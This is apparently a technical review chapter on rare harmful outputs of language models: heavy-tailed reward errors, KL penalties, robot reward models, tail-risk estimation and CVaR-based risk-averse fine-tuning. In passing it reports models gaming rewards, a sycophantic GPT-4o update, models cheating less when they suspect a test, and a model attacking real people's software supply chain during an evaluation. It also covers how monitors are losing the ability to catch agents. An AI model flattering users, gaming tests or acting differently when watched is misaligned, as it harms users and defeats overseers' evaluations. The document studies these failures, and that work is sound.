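Fluri and colleagues' work applies directly to rare behavior, but it is a worst-case analysis rather than a measurement. A single bad reward model makes the data distribution D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning usually does better than the worst case. They offer their result as one possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules, and call it weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

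### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what happens when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's real usefulness and X is the error.

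The result depends on how quickly the probability of large rewards falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit.

The proof makes very high rewards slightly more common. Choose a threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, since each of these outputs earns more than t. The KL cost is roughly

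(10/t) × log((10/t) / P(reward > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm can grow much more slowly than t, so the required KL divergence goes to zero. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the required KL divergence stays about the same. The table gives KL divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Original probability of a reward above t | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
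|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| e^(−t) (exponential tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

The same holds for any number in place of 10, so with a heavy tail the reward can rise without limit. But if usefulness, V, is itself light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the original model goes to zero can't be noticeably more useful on average than that model.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough can make the best policy arbitrarily useful. They concede that X and V don't seem to be independent in practice. The theorem also covers only average usefulness, so a chatbot with a very high average could still give a lethal answer once in a thousand times.

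### The price of a thousandfold increase

The KL penalty is weak against rare outputs even without a heavy tail. Suppose training raises the lethal answer from one in a million to one in a thousand and shrinks everything else in proportion. The exact KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats.

Drawing 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward produces a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats when no two rewards are equal, about 300 times as much as the increase in lethal answers produces. Over a billion conversations, that increase would raise the number of lethal answers from a thousand to a million.

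At β = 0.02, the penalty for this change is about 0.00012. The average reward rises by more than that if the reward model scores the lethal answer just 0.12 above the others. The penalty is small because KL averages over the policy's outputs, and 999 out of 1,000 of them are almost as probable as before.

A limit on the total KL divergence can't rule out a large relative increase in a rare behavior. Whether training produces such an increase depends on the reward model's errors and on which answers are sampled during training.

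### The tails of two real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, then used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on the chatbot's text both looked approximately normal, and a normal distribution has a light tail. The Starling scores on random tokens were ambiguous. One outlier might suggest a heavier tail, but random tokens are a poor model of chatbot text.

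Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average reward would be only about 0.026 higher. The theorem, by contrast, allows unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence.

These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart less likely for reward models like these two, although light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are also light-tailed. The measurements provide much less evidence about rare answers in ordinary language, because a sample of 16,000 texts has only a 1.6 percent chance of including something that occurs once in a million. The sequence in the search also required a large KL divergence, 13.35 nats, because Llama would almost never write it (its log-probability is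 near −1,340). Lethal advice in fluent English is far more probable, and raising its probability from one in a million to 1 percent would require only 0.08 nats.

Kwa and colleagues add that policies other than the low-KL ones in their theorem also have high reward, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A light-tailed or bounded reward would prevent the catastrophic version, but a bounded reward can remove the incentive to take huge losses into account, as in their example of a stock-trading program with clipped rewards. For the same reason, a lower limit on a chatbot's reward would also limit the penalty for a lethal answer.

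### A penalty that reacts to large ratios

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a different penalty. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 between a policy π and the original model π₀ is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) × log Σ π(a)^α π₀(a)^(1−α),

where the sum runs over all answers a. It approaches KL as α approaches 1. Larger values of α give more weight to answers that have become much more probable than before.

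Their bound covers rewards whose tails satisfy P(|reward| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K. At θ = 2 the tail is like that of a normal distribution, and below 1 it may be heavy. After subtracting the original model's average from the reward, they prove that the gain in average reward is at most

C × (2^(1/θ) × (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the scale of the rewards and c depends only on α and θ. A fixed limit on D_α thus gives a finite limit on the reward, even with heavy tails.

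For the increase from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence of order 2 is ln(1.998), or 0.69 nats, which is a real improvement at 117 times the KL divergence. But for small probabilities it is roughly the square of the new probability divided by the old one, so it remains small for still rarer outputs. An increase from one in a billion to one in a million gives only 0.001 nats. The theorem also limits how far the reward can be inflated, but doesn't limit harm.

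Zhang and colleagues also analyzed best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They find that the selected answer's reward grows no faster than a power of log n, even with heavy tails. Best-of-n also limits rare answers, because it can't raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of n. With 16 draws, an answer with a one-in-a-million probability can reach at most 16 in a million.

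The experiments used a reward made artificially heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then fell sharply. With Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score usually rose and then leveled off. A similar contrast appeared when a policy learned to exploit a reward model with meaningless token sequences.

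These experiments support using the new penalty against common exploitation of a reward model. They don't test rare harm, because each evaluation in the first experiment used only 128 prompts and relied on another learned model as the judge. The researchers also acknowledge that widely used open reward models usually look light-tailed, so they had to create the heavy tail themselves.

### Robot reward models that see mostly successes

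Robotics offers a more direct test of what happens when the training data lack failures. A robot reward model uses a video of a robot and its instruction to score how well the task is going. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 114 methods and found that these models learn mostly from successful demonstrations and artificial failures.

Reward models trained on artificial failures can misjudge real ones. A common way to create these failures is to play a video of a successful attempt backward and lower the score as it plays, but a real robot dropping a cup doesn't look like a rewound video. Other methods cut a video short or pair it with the wrong instruction, but neither shows a robot putting the right object in the wrong place.

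For their own benchmark, Liang and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots on 52 tasks and tested 27 evaluators, including general-purpose models that take images and text. They marked 17,381 one-second intervals in which progress on the task changed, and 1,702 of these were setbacks. About half of the setbacks ended a failed attempt. The table shows how often various models recognized three other kinds of setback. For these results, the general-purpose models saw each video's frames in order.

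| Setback | Number | Share recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped object or failed release | 704 | General-purpose models: 12–39% |
| Object put in the wrong place | 54 | General-purpose models: 0–6% |
| Loss of something already achieved | 66 | RoboReward: 0%; VLAC-Cut: 15%; Robometer: 55%; Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B): 68% |

The higher figures partly reflect false alarms. The median specialized model flagged a setback in a quarter of the intervals in which the robot was making progress. The general-purpose models rarely flagged setbacks at all.

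Many models also gave failed runs too much credit. The benchmark included 34 runs in which the robot had no effect or broke a condition of the task. The best model, Flora-Rewarder, gave 3 percent of these runs a final score at least as high as the median for completed runs, while the worst, VLAC-8B, did so for 72 percent.

The best models were much better at comparing whole runs. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the most complete run in 85 percent of tasks, compared with 44 percent for a random choice. A developer could reasonably use such a model to choose among recordings, but training a policy on its moment-to-moment scores would be riskier.

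In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained policies for a simulated robot against frozen reward models that judged only camera images. In one task, the robot had to open a middle drawer, and it could fail by opening the upper drawer further instead. According to Liang and colleagues, the study shows that this kind of training can raise both the success rate and the rate of failures with the wrong object. A test that counted only successes would make such a policy look like a clear improvement.

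The survey's results fit the idea that the errors come from a lack of failures in the training data, but they don't prove it. VLAC-Cut learned from real failures and recoveries, and it was the best specialized model overall at detecting setbacks from a single camera. It still missed 85 percent of the 66 lost achievements, though these came from only seven runs.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, tested the cause more directly by comparing three robot reward models with human judgments of real robot videos. The models correctly ranked 72 to 77 percent of pairs of simple pick-and-place runs, but only 52 to 62 percent of pairs on tasks with tools. Guessing would give 50 percent. In one video, a robot was supposed to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. When the lid struck the bowl, the reward from all three models kept rising.

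They then added examples of failure to one model's prompt. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of those videos raised it by about 10 percent even on the hardest tasks. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller for failures that nobody has recorded.

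The robot studies show that a critic can misjudge failures that its training data seldom contain, but those failures were not rare in use. Drops and failed releases made up 4 percent of the intervals in the benchmark. A developer whose policy fails this often has many chances to notice the problem and collect examples.

### A common fault that the reward favored

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then withdrew it because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This failure of a reward signal had a different cause from the others in this section.

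OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. The company believed that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

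Agreeable answers were probably common in training, and the new signal favored some of them. More user ratings of the same kind would only have reinforced a reward model's high scores for flattery. By contrast, a reward model that overrates a lethal answer of a kind missing from its training data would probably improve if labelers rated a few examples. A later section examines this remedy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

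That speed was possible because the fault was common. If the update had raised the rate of lethal drug advice from one answer in a billion to one in a million, two days of monitoring would probably have shown nothing unusual. OpenAI did not publish how often the sycophantic answers occurred or how often they led to serious harm, so the case does not measure rare outcomes.

User ratings would also be a poor way to catch lethal advice, because a patient may well give a clear and confident answer a thumbs-up before taking the drugs.

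## Measuring harmful outputs that appear once in thousands of samples

A developer can look for rare harmful answers before release by asking the model the same question thousands of times, instead of relying on users to report them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers at New York University and Columbia University did this with 313 harmful requests, including one for instructions on writing an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. The requests come from StrongREJECT, a publicly available safety benchmark, and contain no jailbreaks. Five safety-trained models answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.

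| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look almost perfectly safe when each request gets one answer. A request counts in the last column if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so Llama-3.1-8B may still refuse most of these requests nearly every time. But someone who asked often enough would apparently get help with about three-quarters of the requests.

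### Ten thousand chances for the judge to be wrong

A small language model judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted 0.75 or more as harmful. Occasional mistakes by the judge matter far more with 10,000 answers per request than with one. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request with no harmful answers still has a 63 percent chance of at least one flag, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

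The result for Olmo-3-7B limits how much of the table false alarms can explain. That model had flagged answers on 17.9 percent of requests. If every flag was a mistake and the error rate was uniform, that rate would be about one in 51,000 answers. At the same error rate, about two-thirds of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B would still have a truly harmful answer.

The judge's error rate may differ between models, though. A long answer that discusses the topic before declining is probably easier to misjudge than a short refusal. False alarms could therefore account for all of Olmo-3-7B's figure and a larger part of the others.

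The researchers list the judge's mistakes as a limitation of their study but report no false-positive rate. They print one flagged answer, a warning that making a false passport is illegal followed by general steps for making one. A fuller check would take little work where it matters most, because if the judge flagged only one of a request's 10,000 answers, a person could read that answer.

### Importance sampling

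Sampling ten thousand answers to each of 313 requests produces more than three million answers per model, which still isn't enough to measure a rate of one in a million. Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it draws them from a second distribution, called the proposal, in which harmful answers are common. It then corrects the estimate for the difference between the proposal and the model's own distribution.

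Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls x harmful and 0 if not. Then

probability of harm = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × h(x).

The last sum is an average over answers drawn from q, so k such answers x₁, ..., x_k give the estimate

(1/k) Σ_i (p(x_i)/q(x_i)) × h(x_i).

Suppose the medical chatbot gives its lethal answer once in a million times and the proposal gives it once in ten. Each lethal answer then gets a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. A sample of 1,000 answers from the proposal contains about 100 lethal ones, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million, which is the correct rate. The typical error is about 9.5 percent of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 110 million answers to be that accurate.

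Real savings are much smaller, because harmful answers come in many forms and the proposal may miss some of them. Suppose half of the chatbot's lethal answers are in another language, and the proposal gives those only as often as the chatbot does, once in two million answers. Out of 2,000 samples of 1,000 answers each, about 1,999 will contain no such answer and will give an estimate of about half the true rate. The remaining sample will contain one, which has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about one in a thousand. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all samples is exactly right, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get a number that is too low.

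The ideal proposal distribution would produce only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the model being tested. Every weight would then equal the true rate of harmful answers, so a single sample would be enough. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so for each model the researchers used a less safe version as the proposal, choosing the one whose estimates should vary least.

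### From falling robots to chatbots

Researchers used this method in reinforcement learning before they applied it to chatbots. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had trained for 300,000 episodes and fell in about one of every 110,000. Testing it on 300,000 random episodes would have had a 6.5 percent chance of showing no falls.

"Rigorous Agent Evaluation" trains a network to predict the chance that a humanoid will fall from each starting position. The finished humanoid fell too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network was trained on falls from earlier in training, when the humanoid was clumsier. The paper then tests the riskier positions more often and weights the results to correct for this oversampling.

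This method needed a median of 33 episodes to find one fall by the humanoid, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Estimating how often the humanoid fell to within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. In simulated driving, the reduction was 14-fold. Measuring the failure rate takes more episodes than finding one failure because the test has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the easiest one to find. The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures.

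*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a similar reduction in sampling for chatbots. Its method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. The researchers also used harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an invented octopus, to measure how often two models made things up or flattered the user. These questions are closer to the medical case, in which the patient's question is innocent. The advantage over ordinary sampling was larger for flattery, which was the rarer fault.

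These comparisons can't confirm estimates for the rarest harmful answers. The reference for each request was a sample of 10,000 answers. If ten of them were harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The researchers also left out requests whose reference sample contained no harmful answers. The comparisons therefore support estimates only down to about one in 10,000, and the much smaller estimates that the method sometimes produces remain unchecked.

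### Small changes in wording

Estimates that took less compute let the researchers test how much the risk depends on a request's exact wording. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28 percent.

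The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that rewording a request can make harmful answers more likely. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 tries at each wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and 61 percent of the worst rewordings. A typical rewording would make less difference than the worst one. Still, a low rate of harmful answers to one version of a question about two drugs is weak evidence that the rate will be low when a patient asks the same question in their own words.

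### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

A company can test only a tiny part of what its users will ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the most dangerous query in a large deployment from the most dangerous ones in a small test. For each query they computed the probability p of a harmful answer, then converted it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

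which rises with p. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggest that among the riskiest queries the share S(ψ) with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth riskiest has a one-in-100-million chance, which is roughly what the developer would expect for the riskiest of only 100 queries. Testing ten times as many queries therefore halves the exponent, from 8 to 4. If that trend continues, the exponent will halve again with each further tenfold increase, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries would have about a one-in-100 chance and the riskiest of 100,000 about a one-in-ten chance. If the developer had drawn just one answer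 to each of the 1,000 test queries, all of them would almost certainly have been harmless.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Underestimates are usually worse for safety than overestimates, and the method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

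Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when each query is answered once. This chance can be high even when the risk from each query is small, because the risks add up across queries.

Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one specific harmful text, which doesn't require sampling, and didn't count other wordings of the same information. Importance sampling could provide more realistic probabilities for such forecasts. A more basic limitation is that the forecasts assume the trend line continues beyond the tested queries. If a chatbot gives lethal advice about only one pair of drugs, and nobody asks about that pair in the test, the ten riskiest queries may contain no sign of it.

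### Probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling works only if the proposal distribution produces harmful examples. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has looked for ways to estimate a probability without such examples.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods estimated how often random input would make a model choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton calculated the ground-truth probabilities from about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

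The main new method in "Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" records the model's internal activations just before it chooses a token. It splits each recording into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent. The 65,536 recordings yield about 4.3 billion combinations. For example, if an output needs two conditions that each occur once in 10,000 inputs, the recordings will contain several examples of each condition but probably none where both occur. Treating the conditions as independent gives a joint probability of one in 100 million, which is far too low if they tend to occur together.

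Importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both did better than ordinary sampling. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledges in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that its approach had not beaten importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still think the approach is worth pursuing, because searching for examples is sometimes hopeless. If a model scrambled its input with a secure cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

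*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies a problem with how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Some methods often returned an estimate of zero, which Wu and Hilton's measure of error could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the correct answers, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that accepts zeros and a new estimator that divides a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, an event with a one-in-a-million chance can be divided into six steps with a one-in-ten chance each.

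When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator was more accurate than the older method based on recombined activations in two of three cases on the same kind of small model, and about as accurate in the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a developer looking for lethal answers might reasonably prefer it.

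### What the judge and the test leave out

Suppose a judge recognizes a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. Ordinary sampling and importance sampling then both estimate

sp + f(1 − p)

instead of the true rate p. If p is one in a million and f is one in 100,000, the result is about 11 times too high even when the judge catches every harmful answer. If the judge doesn't know that the two drugs are dangerous together, s is zero and the lethal answers add nothing to the estimate. The Alignment Research Center's proposal also assumes a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, which the organization says it doesn't know how to build.

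The test must also resemble real use, which is harder to arrange if the model can recognize a test. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 times when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 99 percent of evaluations and 1 percent of real conversations, the measured rate will be about one in 100,000, roughly a hundredth of the rate in real conversations, and taking more samples won't correct the error.

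There is some direct evidence that a model can cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 percent of attempts instead of 34 percent, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and a model that only suspects a test may react less than one that is told about it.

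Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared to shape a real choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

Suspecting that it is in a simulation doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people uninvolved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Believing that nothing is real can therefore raise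 the measured rate of harm, and the researchers advise evaluators to take harmful behavior seriously even when the model shows this belief.

A developer could check an estimated rate of harmful outputs by comparing it with the rate observed through monitoring after release. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

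Test awareness probably matters less for the lethal drug advice if the chatbot gives it because it has not learned about the interaction, since it will then make the same mistake in a test. It matters most for a model that behaves well only to pass tests. The Alignment Research Center developed its approach partly for such a model, which would sometimes mistake a test for real use and then act harmfully. Those mistakes might be too rare for any search to find, but they would still make a catastrophe far more likely than with a harmless model. A good enough estimator could detect that difference without an example of such a mistake. So far, researchers have tried such estimators only on models with at most four layers and outputs one token long.

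## Giving the worst outputs more weight in language-model training

One way to make a chatbot give fewer harmful answers is to replace the average reward in RLHF with CVaR, the average reward over the worst fraction of cases. RAIL used CVaR for simulated robots. It gives bad answers more influence on training, but only if the policy produces them during training. RePULSe trains a second model to produce bad answers, so training can keep lowering their probability after the policy has almost stopped giving them.

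### Training on the worst answers in each batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, brought CVaR into RLHF. Let R be an answer's reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Standard RLHF maximizes the average of R over all answers. Their method, risk-averse RLHF, maximizes it over only a tail fraction f of them, such as 0.2 for the worst fifth. Each update has three steps:

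1. The policy writes one continuation for each of 128 prompts.
2. A fixed reward model scores the continuations.
3. The algorithm keeps only the lowest-scoring ones and updates the policy on those.

A policy that trains only on failures has no successes to learn from, so the method shrinks the batch gradually. It keeps all 128 continuations for the first 30 updates, then gradually fewer until it reaches the tail fraction 95 percent of the way through training. The tail fraction was 40 percent (52 continuations) for the movie-review task and 20 percent (26 continuations) for the Wikipedia-comment task. Only the last ten of the 194 updates on movie reviews used the full tail weighting.

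The policy had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, or continue Wikipedia comments and other web text without toxic language. The table shows average rewards on the worst test prompts (higher is better). The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs, except for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), which had only one run.

| Task and model | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
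| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The gains on Wikipedia comments and web text are clear. They also didn't make results on ordinary prompts worse, at least by the reward model's scores, since GPT-J's average over all prompts rose from 1.01 to 1.24. But standard RLHF with a weaker KL penalty, which also lets the model change more, might have achieved some of the same improvement. GPT-2's perplexity on a fixed set of positive reviews, a measure of how badly it predicts them, rose from 44.3 to 47.4, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute to more aggressive changes to the model.

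Higher scores don't always mean better text. One test prompt described a movie as awful and its plot as stupid, then ended mid-sentence with "The acting." The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved." This continuation raised the sentiment score but made no sense in that review.

The method draws one continuation per prompt and compares all of them together, so its tail consists mostly of continuations of hard prompts. In the Wikipedia task, 30 percent of the training prompts were toxic, more than enough to fill the worst 20 percent. A patient's question about two drugs is an easier prompt, and the chatbot's usual answer is good, so it would fall outside the tail. Risk-averse RLHF therefore reduces averaging failures when the bad answers are common enough to appear in a batch, but it does not reduce sampling failures.

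### How much weight the tail can add

Suppose a developer trains the medical chatbot on batches of 512 answers and updates it on only the worst 1 percent, or about five answers. A lethal answer with a probability of one in a million makes up one ten-thousandth of that tail. Its average weight in training rises a hundredfold, but 99.99 percent of the tail consists of less bad answers.

| Answers used for the update | Number in a batch of 512 | Increase in the lethal answer's weight | Average share of those answers that are lethal |
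|---|---|---|---|
| All | 512 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Worst 20% | 102 | 5 times | 1 in 200,000 |
| Worst 1% | 5 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst single answer | 1 | 512 times | 1 in 1,950 |

Most batches contain no lethal answer, however the answers are weighted. In those batches, the five worst answers might be rude or vague, and the update corrects those faults. Narrowing the tail can raise an answer's weight by a factor of at most 512, because the tail must contain at least one of the batch's 512 answers.

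Even exact gradients would leave the lethal answer declining slowly. In the chatbot with two answers, CVaR equals the safe answer's reward minus pΔ/f, as long as the lethal probability p is below f. Every gradient is then 1/f times as large as before, and the 1/t law becomes

1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) + 2ηΔt/f.

With f = 0.01 and the same units as before, p takes 90,000 steps instead of nine million to fall from one in a million to one in ten million. A run of 10,400 steps, the length of DeepSeek's R1-Zero training, would roughly halve the lethal probability instead of lowering it by 1 percent. This is a large improvement, but about 500 answers in a billion would still be lethal.

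### One model for many tail fractions

Risk-averse RLHF fixes the tail fraction before training, so a developer who wants a more cautious chatbot for medicine than for fiction has to train two models. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes the tail fraction as an input.

They also changed which answers count as the tail by computing CVaR separately for each prompt and then averaging over prompts. Each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt, so a lethal answer to an ordinary prompt would be in the tail for that prompt even if answers to toxic prompts scored worse.

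The algorithm uses the form of CVaR with an adjustable threshold ν, applied to rewards instead of costs. A small network predicts ν for each prompt and tail fraction f. An answer with reward R contributes ν to the objective if R is above ν, and ν − (ν − R)/f if R is below it. Training draws a prompt and a tail fraction at random, samples several answers, and updates the policy and the threshold network together. A second small network converts the tail fraction into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the policy's attention layers. These additions enlarge a 70-million-parameter model by about 1 percent.

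Liu and colleagues trained this model on tail fractions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at fractions in between. The table shows CVaR at two of the test fractions, where higher is better. The other rows show models trained with risk-averse RLHF.

| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Movie reviews, worst 20% | Movie reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
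| A separate model for each test fraction | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Trained only on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

The adjustable model was almost as good as separate models. A language-model judge gave broadly similar results, choosing the separate models' answers in 52 to 56 percent of the safety comparisons.

The last row is good evidence that tail weighting helps with fairly common bad answers, since the model trained on nearly the whole distribution did much worse on the safety task's worst fifth. There is less evidence that the adjustment is needed. On safety, the model trained on the worst tenth was about as good as the adjustable one even at 80 percent. That may be because the safety score measures only harmfulness, so a chatbot that refused everything could score well. On movie reviews, the most cautious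 model lost about 0.1 at 80 percent, but the standard deviations were 0.2 or more.

This method also addresses failures caused by averaging. The smallest tail fraction used in training was 0.1, which gives a rare answer ten times its usual weight. Liu and colleagues prove that performance at fractions between those used in training is within ε + 2Lh of the best possible, where ε is the largest shortfall at the trained fractions and h is the largest gap between them. L is inversely proportional to the smallest tail fraction allowed, so lowering that fraction from 0.1 to one in a million would make L 100,000 times as large and the bound too loose to be useful in practice.

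There is also no rule for choosing the tail fraction. Liu and colleagues note that energy-planning studies often use 0.01 to 0.1. They also warn that someone could choose a large fraction to make a model less careful, and they recommend that developers in fields such as medicine restrict users to a tested range.

### Constraining the whole distribution of harm

A developer can also keep harm out of the reward and limit it separately. Safe RLHF trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximizes average reward while keeping average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies only to the average, it can still allow rare, extremely harmful answers. If the limit is −10 and ordinary answers have a cost of −11, one answer in a million can have a cost of nearly a million while the average stays below the limit.

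Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost instead. Let Q(u) be the cost that a fraction u of answers stay at or below. If Q_policy(u) ≤ Q_original(u) for every u, the policy's costs are no higher than the original model's at any point in the distribution. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. Since two distributions often cross, the training constraint measures the total improvement:

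∫ w(u) × max(Q_original(u) − Q_policy(u), 0) du ≥ κ.

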